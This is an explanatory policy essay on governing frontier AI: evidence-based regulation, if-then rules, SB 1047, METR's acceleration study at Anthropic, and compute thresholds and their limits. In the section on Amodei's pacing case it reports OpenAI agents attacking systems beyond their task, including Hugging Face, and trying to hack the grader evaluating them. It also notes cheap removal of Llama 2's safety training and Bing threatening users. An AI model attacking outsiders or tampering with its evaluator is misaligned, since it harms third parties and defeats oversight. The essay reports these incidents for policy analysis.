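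Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that slow initial effects do not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. It nonetheless suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, because a country facing such an unusual technology would be at risk if it slowed its own defences.

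Some politicians and investors wanted proof of danger before any new law. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to California's governor in 2024 that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models caused mass casualties. The venture capitalist Martin Casado asked for evidence of *marginal* risk, the harm that AI adds to what people can already do with existing computer systems. This is a sensible test of danger, and the white paper had adopted nearly the same one, counting an ability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raised the risk. It is harder to decide what a government should do while the evidence is missing.

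Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, answer the argument that regulation should wait for more evidence by distinguishing two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, much as food regulators ban an ingredient. Process regulation governs how developers go about their work, much as food regulators require nutrition labels. A lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but it is a reason to adopt process regulation, because process regulation produces the missing evidence.

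They also argue that the available evidence about AI tends to understate its dangers. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, since a court may later read the documents. A record of safety can also mislead. The *Challenger* space shuttle flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed during launch.

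Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would generate information, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, reports on computing resources, protection for whistleblowers and prompt reports of incidents. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 as of February 2025, and the United States had fully adopted one.

Their reply supports only part of the conclusion. It gives governments a strong reason to require disclosure before anyone has demonstrated a catastrophe, but almost no reason to require a licence or block a release. They may also underestimate costs when they treat the paperwork from a badly placed threshold as practically negligible, since outside assessments and detailed records cost more than registration. Still, serious opponents of early regulation mostly object to substantive rules, such as licensing. Narayanan and Kapoor,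 for example, favour transparency requirements, incident reports and whistleblower protection, which they expect to help whichever way AI develops.

### Slow laws and late damages

One objection to regulating early is that the law will be wrong as well as slow, since few deny that legislatures are slow. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took this view of the period before 2025 in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He recalled that people could already see the possible dangers in 2023 and 2024, but not the exact form they would take or how to test for them. A detailed statute might therefore have created pointless duties and missed the most important risks.

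Waiting has its own risk, though, because a government may act without a suitable law. In June 2026, according to the national-security publication Lawfare, the Trump administration banned worldwide access to an Anthropic model and barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model, for fear of cyberattacks. It lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. The executive can therefore act within days, but companies can't predict what it will do, and Kapoor and Narayanan count decisions that bypass the normal process of government among the marks of "extraordinary" intervention. This is an argument for passing a law in advance, since it can at least specify what evidence officials need and how a company may appeal.

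The premise about damages rests on a familiar problem in the economics of law, which is that a company can't pay out more than it owns. Suppose a developer with assets of $50 billion is considering a release with a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. The developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected payout is $0.5 billion, a twentieth of the expected harm. It would have a financial reason to go ahead with a release that makes society much worse off. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but only up to the amount insurers are willing to cover.

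Victims would also have to show that the model caused the harm, which is difficult if a criminal used several tools. Narayanan and Kapoor think that liability suits AI better than advance rules do, but they acknowledge that causation is a problem and that the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful development. Liability may work well enough for smaller harms, and it works better alongside early process rules. If the law requires developers to record the dangers they find, a company can't protect itself by writing nothing down, and a court can later compare what the company knew with what it did.

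### Rules that wait for a capability

An if-then rule, as it is often called, is a middle position between regulating now and waiting for proof. The legislature passes the rule early, but its more burdensome requirements take effect only if tests show a model has a specified capability. For example, a statute might at first require a developer only to test whether its model can guide a novice through making a pathogen and to report the results. If the model can, the developer may not release it without safeguards that outside experts have checked.

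An if-then statute would answer much of the demand for evidence, because the heavy duties would not apply until the evidence existed, and legislators would not have to start drafting after the danger had arrived. Amodei's approach in his June essay is similar, but it leaves the binding rules to a second law, whereas an if-then statute would already contain them. He supported transparency laws first and binding rules once the risks were clear. By June he judged that they were clear, and he proposed compulsory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, with a government power to block releases. Congress would have to pass these rules separately, and he wrote in the same essay that it can take several years to act.

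LawAI defends a related policy of "optionality", reasoning that transformative AI may well arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what risks it will bring, and that government will have to oversee it in some way. *Radical Optionality* likewise warns that governments are tempted to delay when they are uncertain, and that delay is also risky.

If-then rules depend on tests to detect the capability that triggers them, and the person best placed to notice it usually works for the developer. If capabilities can emerge unexpectedly, the rules will also have gaps, because drafters can't write a trigger for an ability they have not thought of. A workable if-then law therefore also needs process rules, including requirements to report unexpected behaviour and to give outsiders some access.

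### SB 1047 as a test case

California nearly enacted a law based on this whole argument in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 that February to reduce the risk of catastrophe from models more advanced than any then known to exist. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train, along with versions of them fine-tuned at a cost of over $10 million. It would have applied to companies that did business in California, even if they were based elsewhere.

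Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess the risks and submit a statement that it had taken reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a weapon or at least $500 million of damage from an attack on infrastructure. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year. The bill also included protections for whistleblowers and plans for a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

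Most of the bill was what Casper and colleagues call process regulation, since the protocol, the audit and the whistleblower rules would have produced information. The shutdown requirement and the duty of reasonable care went further, and a developer might have had to hold back a model to meet the duty of care. Opponents concentrated on these two provisions. Wiener softened the bill in August, replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and removing a proposed new agency and the penalty of perjury.

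AI researchers were divided over the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, while Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with them for work on neural networks, opposed it. Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Center for AI Safety also supported the bill, and Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng, Nancy Pelosi and OpenAI opposed it. OpenAI's opposition is in tension with its leaders' call a year earlier for an authority that could inspect the most powerful systems. It is also in tension with the complaint that the bill would help the largest companies and hurt small ones, though a company may misjudge its own interests.

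The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. He argued that smaller models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He wanted rules that could adapt as the technology changed, and insisted that California's approach rest on empirical evidence and science.

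Most of these reasons concern how the bill selects models, not its aim of preventing catastrophe. His point about smaller models is sound, since a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations can still be among the most capable of its day. But this is a reason to write a wider law, and the veto left models of every size free of the bill's duties. His point about high-risk settings is less convincing, because a general-purpose model is used in many settings and its developer can't know in advance which of millions of users will try to build a weapon with it.

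The demand for evidence applies better to the bill's substantive parts than to its audits and protocols, as later legislation suggests. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure and does not require yearly audits or the ability to shut a model down.

### Mythos and the systems that already exist

In 2024, the danger from systems more capable than those in use was a forecast. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too dangerous for general release because it was much better at hacking software than earlier models. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair flaws the model had found in widely used software. The Foundation for American Innovation's *No to Laissez Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* notes that some people doubted the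 danger, but that partners including JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft seemed to take it seriously. Those companies gave up little by joining and got early access to a powerful tool, so their participation is only modest evidence of the danger. The federal restrictions of June are somewhat better evidence, although officials soon reversed them.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* said the episode moved AI risk "from theory to reality" for many people, and also warned against letting alarm concentrate control over AI. Amodei wrote in June that the risks had become undeniable, and expected biological risks to follow soon.

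Mythos partly confirms the second premise but also shows that it is partly out of date. The white paper predicted that a later generation of models would have dangerous abilities that those of 2023 lacked, and Mythos has such abilities in hacking. But legislators who cite "future systems" may now be describing models that companies have already built and are using privately. No statute required Anthropic to hold Mythos back, and a less cautious developer could have released an equivalent model.

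The same events partly support the case for resilience. Project Glasswing used a dangerous capability for defence, much as Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, although they called the project insufficient on its own because schools, hospitals and power grids also need help. But resilience here depended on restricting access to the model, because the project would have achieved much less if attackers had received it on the same day.

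### Acceleration inside the laboratories

A company can also use an unreleased model to build the next one. From August to October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal Anthropic data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

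The figure comes mainly from an index that combines the scores of Anthropic's models on many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

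The estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than others. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic also redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Some acceleration still seems very likely, since even the low estimates are above one.

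Anthropic's safety policy contains an if-then rule on this subject, so the middle position could be tested in 2026. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the rule's threshold. It is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI doing the research.

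In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its work significantly, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was more hesitant in an unpublished version of the report. In that version, it estimated the speed-up at slightly under a factor of two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall factor might be above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

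METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its case on the same risk. Cotra, a METR employee who did not work on the acceleration study, thought that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by early November. A few days later, the company stated in an amended securities filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

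The rule did eventually take effect, and outside evaluators could compare the company's statements with its private data only because Anthropic gave them access. But for about three months, whether the rule applied depended on the difference between 1.97 and 2, in a quantity that nobody can measure to within 10 percent, and the company that would bear the consequences made the decision. A legislature that copied this approach would need to give the decision to someone else, and might do better to set the trigger low enough that reasonable measurements agree on whether it has been met.

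### Amodei's case for pacing

In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the improvement of AI models. One was the acceleration, and the other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. One target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack into the "grader" that was evaluating their performance. They injured no one and did little economic damage, and Amodei reported similar but less severe incidents at other companies, including his own. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines.

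He still thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from them about controlling dangerous systems. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. The models of 2026 misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he believed even one or two extra years before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk. This case for slowing down depends on what researchers can do with the time, which the advocates of a pause in 2023 had left rather vague.

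Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself to the first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he rejected a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, and outlined legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. (Waiting periods and limits on research computing are among the ways to impose such a pace.)

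His position gives him unusual knowledge and an obvious commercial interest. He wrote in September that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. A slowdown that binds every rival also benefits a company near the front. METR's study independently supports his statement about acceleration. His forecast about the internet is his own judgement, and he gave no calculation for it.

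### Before release is no longer early enough

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues noted that companies use models internally before releasing them and might never make some of them generally available. They gave this as a reason to consider licensing development as well as release. This was a side issue then, but it had become central by late 2026, because the acceleration METR measured came from AI used inside a company, and the agents in the OpenAI incident attacked outsiders while they were being evaluated. A law that applies only from release would take effect too late to address either problem.

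Narayanan and Kapoor would probably dispute how much this matters. They hold that benefits and risks arise mainly from deployment, so the speed at which laboratories improve their methods does not directly affect harm. On their view, hospitals and banks will still adopt new systems slowly, however quickly researchers produce them. This argument seems right for accidents in hospitals and banks. It is less reassuring about attackers, who don't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in their 2026 essay. It also fits the OpenAI incident poorly, because that incident shows that harm can begin inside a laboratory, although it did little damage and so doesn't show how large such harm could become.

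Anyone can see that a company has released a model, but regulators can't see one that a company uses only for its own research unless the company tells them, an evaluator works inside the company, or they can observe something that the research needs.

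## Why regulators turn to computing power

A regulator can learn about models that a company keeps to itself by watching what the company needs to build them: data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power. Computing power is the hardest of these to hide because it takes buildings full of chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the fullest case for regulating AI through computing power. Its 19 authors, five of them at OpenAI, do not necessarily agree with every claim in it.

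They argue first that compute matters a great deal to frontier models. Training compute grew much faster than the amount of computation a dollar could buy, which doubled only every two years or more. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips, so the leading models needed ever larger installations. They then argue that governments can regulate compute because it is possible to detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, and because very few companies supply the equipment.

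### Seeing a data centre from outside

In 2023 Amazon announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip. The servers alone would draw more than 25 megawatts, as much power as tens of thousands of American homes. A cluster this large also needs a large building, a cooling plant, permits and a connection to the grid, and it is hard to keep all of these secret.

That cluster is small by current standards. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest site in November 2026 was the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts of capacity for computing hardware. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee was second, with 946 megawatts. Both figures exceed the city of San Diego's average power use of about 800 megawatts.

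Epoch AI has no authority to inspect data centers. Its researchers find candidate sites through company announcements, news reports and social media, then study satellite images, permits and sometimes drone or thermal images. If they know the number and type of chips at a site, they multiply the number by the server power needed for each chip. Otherwise they estimate the site's power from the visible cooling equipment. They expect an estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time, so the true figure for Colossus 2 is probably between 680 and 1,320 megawatts.

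The method also works in China, though some estimates have been revised. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* recorded a cut in the power estimate for Huawei's site at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, from 184 to 170 megawatts, and a 16 percent cut in the forecast of the completed site's computing capacity.

Outsiders have more trouble detecting sites below about 100 megawatts, and Sastry and colleagues note that a determined owner could build underground or inside another industrial plant. More fundamentally, nobody can tell what the chips inside a building are doing from its size and power supply.

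### Keeping someone off a chip

Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. While one company is using a chip's full capacity, nobody else can use it. Neither is true of a published algorithm. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. People can also keep copying a research paper after its publisher removes the original.

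Exclusion is easier in one respect when developers rent their chips. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. A government that wanted to stop OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore go to the cloud companies that supply it. Google would be harder to exclude, because it trains models on its own chips and held more AI compute than any other company.

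Governments can't keep computing power from users abroad as reliably as from users at home. Smugglers have taken chips into China despite American export rules, and those rules generally let Chinese customers rent chips that stay outside China, as Epoch AI points out.

### Counting chips and operations

Officials can count chips, and manufacturers publish how many operations each chip can perform per second. From these two numbers, officials can calculate an upper limit on what an owner could have trained. An H100 has a top speed of about 990 trillion FLOP/s. At an average of 30 percent of that speed, 20,000 H100s need about 195 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the higher of the thresholds in law. An owner who has had those chips for three months has almost certainly not trained a model of that size on them.

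But by the same arithmetic, Horinger, a 2026 site with the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, could reach 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Horinger's capacity at only 7 percent of Colossus 2's. Colossus 2 could therefore reach the same total in under four days, or in about five weeks with a tenth of its chips. These figures are rough because they assume that every site is equally efficient and that the chips involved do no other work. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This growth makes it easier to hide a training run of any fixed size inside a large site, even though the site itself is easier to see.

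The total is growing quickly too. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. If sales grow steadily at 2.5-fold a year, chips from the latest 12 months make up about 60 percent of all the AI computing power ever sold, and chips from the latest 24 months about 84 percent. At that pace, a rule that treats a fixed number of chips as exceptional soon becomes outdated. But a new register of chips could cover most of the world's capacity within a year or so, even if it left out every older chip.

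Computing power is quantifiable, but public estimates of AI chip sales are imprecise because chip companies don't consistently disclose their sales. In most of the 90 percent intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper bound is about twice the lower. A regulator with the legal right to ask for sales records would have more accurate counts.

The choice of unit also matters, because counting only operations per second can miss much of the growth in what chips can do. Epoch AI converts other chips into H100s by comparing their top speeds, which leaves out differences in memory and in the connections between chips. On an index that accounts for these differences, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured in operations per second grew 2.6-fold.

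### Data, algorithms and skilled people

Sastry and colleagues rated the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on the same four properties.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
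| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Data and algorithms are poor targets for regulation mainly because anyone who has them can copy them. Companies can limit copying by keeping both secret, and the authors expected frontier developers to reveal less about their algorithms than before, but secrecy also makes it harder for a regulator to find out who is using what. People are easier to see but hard to measure. Citation counts, for example, favour older researchers and vary between fields. Privacy and freedom of association also rightly limit how far a government may control where people work. Employees sometimes restrain a company themselves, as when Google's staff protested against Project Maven, a defence contract, and the company withdrew.

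The authors want some regulation before a finished model exists because finished models have low ratings. Once people have copied a model, nobody can find every computer that runs it.

The ratings are the authors' judgements, and all four properties concern how easily officials can get hold of something, not how closely it is connected to harm. Compute might rate lower on its connection to harm than, say, a collection of data on dangerous viruses.

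### From lithography machines to data centres

Photographs in IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* show an H100's circuit board, on which stacks of memory surround one large processor. Making a device like this takes several companies, and some steps have very few possible suppliers.

Making advanced AI chips depends on ASML, a Dutch company that alone makes the machines that print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Designers such as Nvidia send their plans to a manufacturer, almost always TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the circuits on silicon. TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity for the 3- and 5-nanometre generations of chips, according to Epoch AI. It also controls nearly all of the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory, a fast type that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make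 in quantity. The chips then go into servers, mostly in data centres that belong to the five large cloud companies.

Design is the step that is changing most. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics chips at more than 90 percent in early 2024. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) puts its share of the market for AI chips at about 70 percent, and Epoch AI attributes over 60 percent of total AI computing power to Nvidia. These figures measure different things, so they don't show how far Nvidia's share has fallen.

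Cloud companies are designing more of their own chips. Tom's Hardware reported forecasts that shipments of custom chips would grow by 44.6 percent in 2026, nearly three times as fast as shipments of graphics chips for general sale. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. It has also begun shipping OpenAI's first chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

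A few years ago, a regulator could have used Nvidia's sales records to see where most of the computing power was going. Those records now leave out a large and growing share, including chips that Google orders for its own use. But TSMC makes these custom chips as well as Nvidia's, so officials could still count nearly all of them at the factory. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international register that would follow each advanced chip from its manufacture to its owner. They think unregistered "ghost chips" would be a small problem, because it is so difficult to build a factory that can make chips nearly as good as the best.

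This only works if the governments with power over ASML, TSMC and the memory makers cooperate, and if no rival builds a separate supply chain. Horinger runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, so China has at least the beginnings of one, though it is still small. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that advanced chipmaking may not stay concentrated in so few companies for much longer than it would take to develop and spread chips with built-in controls.

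### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues believe these properties can strengthen three capacities of government. One is *visibility*, which means knowing who is building advanced AI. Cloud companies already record how many hours each customer uses each chip in order to bill for it, and a government could require them to report their largest customers.

*Allocation* means influencing who may build what, and when. American and British programmes that give academic researchers computing time are a mild form of it. Governments could also direct compute towards defensive work, such as cybersecurity, or try to change the pace of AI development as a whole.

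*Enforcement* means stopping people who break the rules. Suppose a law requires outside checks before any training run above 10²⁶ operations. A regulator learns from a cloud company's report that a customer has rented enough chips for such a run, finds no record of the checks, and orders the cloud company to cut the customer off. This would work well against a developer that rents its chips, less well against one that owns them, and not at all against a model that someone has already trained and copied.

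The authors also discuss chips that would stop working when a digital licence expired, and chips that would begin a large training run only after several parties approved it. They call enforcement through hardware "highly speculative". Reporting is much less speculative, since the US executive order of 2023 already required it.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued in 2023 that arms control would be much harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. They wrote that inspectors can count warheads, while AI develops in laboratories and in people's minds. The case for regulating compute is partly a response to this problem, since inspectors can also count chips.

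Sastry and colleagues compare AI training with uranium enrichment. Miners produce ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and centrifuges enrich it for reactors or, if run long enough, for bombs. Similarly, manufacturers turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models that may be harmless or dangerous. Both processes are slow and expensive and need scarce equipment. They admit the comparison is inexact. A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, since it does the processing, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant.

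Nuclear inspectors calculate a country's "breakout time", the shortest time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The 195 days for 20,000 H100s is the same kind of figure.

Chips may be easier to control at the source than nuclear goods. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) reports 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that the main group of nuclear suppliers controls, but only one to three companies at many steps in the AI supply chain. Belfield, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper with Sastry, proposes an international agency to monitor AI safeguards and a treaty that would deny advanced chips to countries that did not comply. He concedes that his plans would be much less compelling if larger training runs stopped producing better models, or if developers learned to spread a run across many sites.

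The comparison is weaker in other respects. Enriched uranium has few uses, while the same chips can train a model, recommend films or forecast the weather. Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so a system that tracked every AI chip would mostly track chips used for other purposes. Chips also give off no radiation, which makes them harder to find at a border. The compute needed for a given AI ability falls as methods improve, whereas the physics of a bomb doesn't change.

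The most serious difference between AI models and nuclear weapons is that a model can be copied. A stolen bomb design is of little use to someone who has no enriched uranium. A stolen model needs no further training, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who used $200 and a single graphics chip to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose parameters were public. Nuclear controls can still work after a design leaks, but controls on training compute do nothing to contain a dangerous model after its parameters leak, so they depend on good security at every company that is allowed to train one.

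The record of nuclear controls is mixed. Governments built them over decades, largely in response to crises, and North Korea obtained weapons anyway. But there has never been an act of nuclear terrorism, and the authors think the controls are probably part of the reason.

### A blunt tool and five safeguards

Sastry and colleagues describe compute governance as a "double-edged sword". A government that can find and stop a dangerous training run can also use that power to watch its citizens, protect favoured companies or entrench an authoritarian regime. Regulators' records of who has how much compute would attract spies. Compute governance is also imprecise. Refusing someone chips prevents medical research as well as weapons research, yet it does little about small specialised models such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins and took fewer than 10²³ operations to train.

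The authors propose five safeguards:

- Leave out consumer devices, other non-AI chips and small amounts of AI computing. They estimate that AI chips for data centres were less than 1 percent of the high-end chips made in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips.
- Use methods that protect privacy, such as technology that would tell an inspector whether a computation followed the rules and nothing else about it.
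- Restrict compute only to prevent harms so large that no one could compensate the victims afterwards.
- Review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year.
- Put limits on officials' powers into law, along with judicial review, protection for whistleblowers and public reports.

Exempting small-scale computing conflicts with the aim of preventing catastrophe, because if the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, people will eventually be able to build dangerous systems on exempt hardware. Extending the controls to ordinary computers would do far more damage to privacy and the economy, and the authors recommend against it. They suggest that compute regulation may determine when a dangerous ability spreads and who has it first, but not whether it spreads. In the meantime, they want governments to use the largest computers to develop defences. Narayanan and Kapoor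 also want better defences, but they expect much less benefit from delaying the spread.

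## How well training compute tracks dangerous capabilities

Officials can detect, count and withhold computing power, but this only helps to prevent catastrophes if the models that take the most compute to train are also the most dangerous. Heim and Koessler divide that assumption into three correlations. Training compute correlates with a model's prediction error, prediction error with its abilities, and its abilities with the risk it poses. None of these correlations is perfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. If each correlation were 0.9, and the deviations at each step were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.73. Nobody knows the real figures because there is no good measure of risk.

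### From compute to prediction error

A language model's *loss* is a measure of how badly it predicts the next token of a text. Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as developers enlarge the model and train it on more text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a well-known version of 2022, often called the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

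L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Researchers find the constants A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to the results of many training runs. E is the error that would remain for any model, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from the model being too small, and the third is the error from training it on too little text. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but more and more slowly.

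Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, a developer with ten times the compute can make both N and D about 3.2 times as large. If α and β were both 0.3, this would reduce the avoidable error by 29 percent, and halving it would take a hundred times the compute.

The evidence for this step is strong. OpenAI fitted a curve to the results of smaller models and predicted GPT-4's final loss very accurately, according to Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. But scaling laws are less exact than the name suggests. One from 2020 led developers to put too much of their compute into larger models and too little into more text, partly because it was based only on small models. Some results have also been hard to replicate, and many rest on fewer than 100 models, since each data point requires paying for a training run.

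The scaling laws also assume that developers can find more text. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will have used all public human-written text by some date between 2026 and 2032. Model-written text may fill the gap, but if it doesn't, extra compute will reduce the loss by less than the scaling laws predict.

### From prediction error to ability

Average loss can fall without anyone knowing which skills have improved. Models with lower loss do better on most tests, but particular abilities can appear late and abruptly. On a few tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, although on some of these, performance improved again once developers scaled up further.

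Some of the abruptness comes from the way researchers score the tests. If a model must get all ten steps of a task right, raising its accuracy on each step from 80 to 90 to 99 percent raises its chance of completing the task from 11 to 35 to 90 percent. Progress therefore looks steady when researchers score single steps but sudden when they score whole tasks. Real attacks are usually more like whole tasks, since a mistake at any stage can ruin them, so a danger may arrive suddenly even if the underlying skill improves smoothly.

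Predictability also varies by skill. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) reports that the ability to write code has improved fairly regularly over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other skills have been much more erratic. The evidence that compute predicts ability is therefore good for ability in general but poor for any particular ability at a particular scale. Hooker points out that no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations over some other number, and research on scaling could not have supplied a justification.

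### From ability to harm

More capable models can help with more dangerous tasks. People also use them more widely and rely on them more, so their failures affect more people. But more capable models also tend to fail less often, and Heim and Koessler thought it impossible to say which effect was larger.

The harm also depends on circumstances outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it, how skilled they are, how well institutions cope with attacks, and whether defenders get the model before attackers do. Hooker adds that two models can take the same compute to train even though only one has had safety training.

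This is the least certain of the three steps, because there have been no AI catastrophes from which to estimate it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) concludes that decisions about whether a risky activity may go ahead should be based on measures of capability and of risk itself, not on compute thresholds.

### A crude measure or a useful filter

Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, went further and called compute thresholds, as governments had designed them, "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Much of her evidence comes from small models that beat large ones. Meta's Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon, which has 180 billion. Cohere's Aya 23, also with 8 billion, outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, the best score among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer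 rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years.

These examples are weaker evidence against compute than they look, because they compare numbers of parameters rather than training compute. A model with 8 billion parameters takes as many operations to train as one with 176 billion if its developer uses 22 times as much text. The models that performed better are also newer, so the examples show that methods improve over time, but not that compute is a bad guide to which models from the same year are the most capable. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* similarly replied that the frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute.

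That reply was stronger when it appeared than it is now. OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, which has the highest compute estimate of any model, led Epoch AI's general index of capabilities with 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering, it scored 164 to Fable's 167, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Compute still seems useful for identifying the few companies worth watching, but it is a poor guide to how their models rank.

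Heim and Koessler's defence depends only on the first of these. They want to use compute as an initial filter to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. Tests of those models would then determine which safeguards their developers must adopt, and developers could drop precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. American environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before they begin a full risk assessment.

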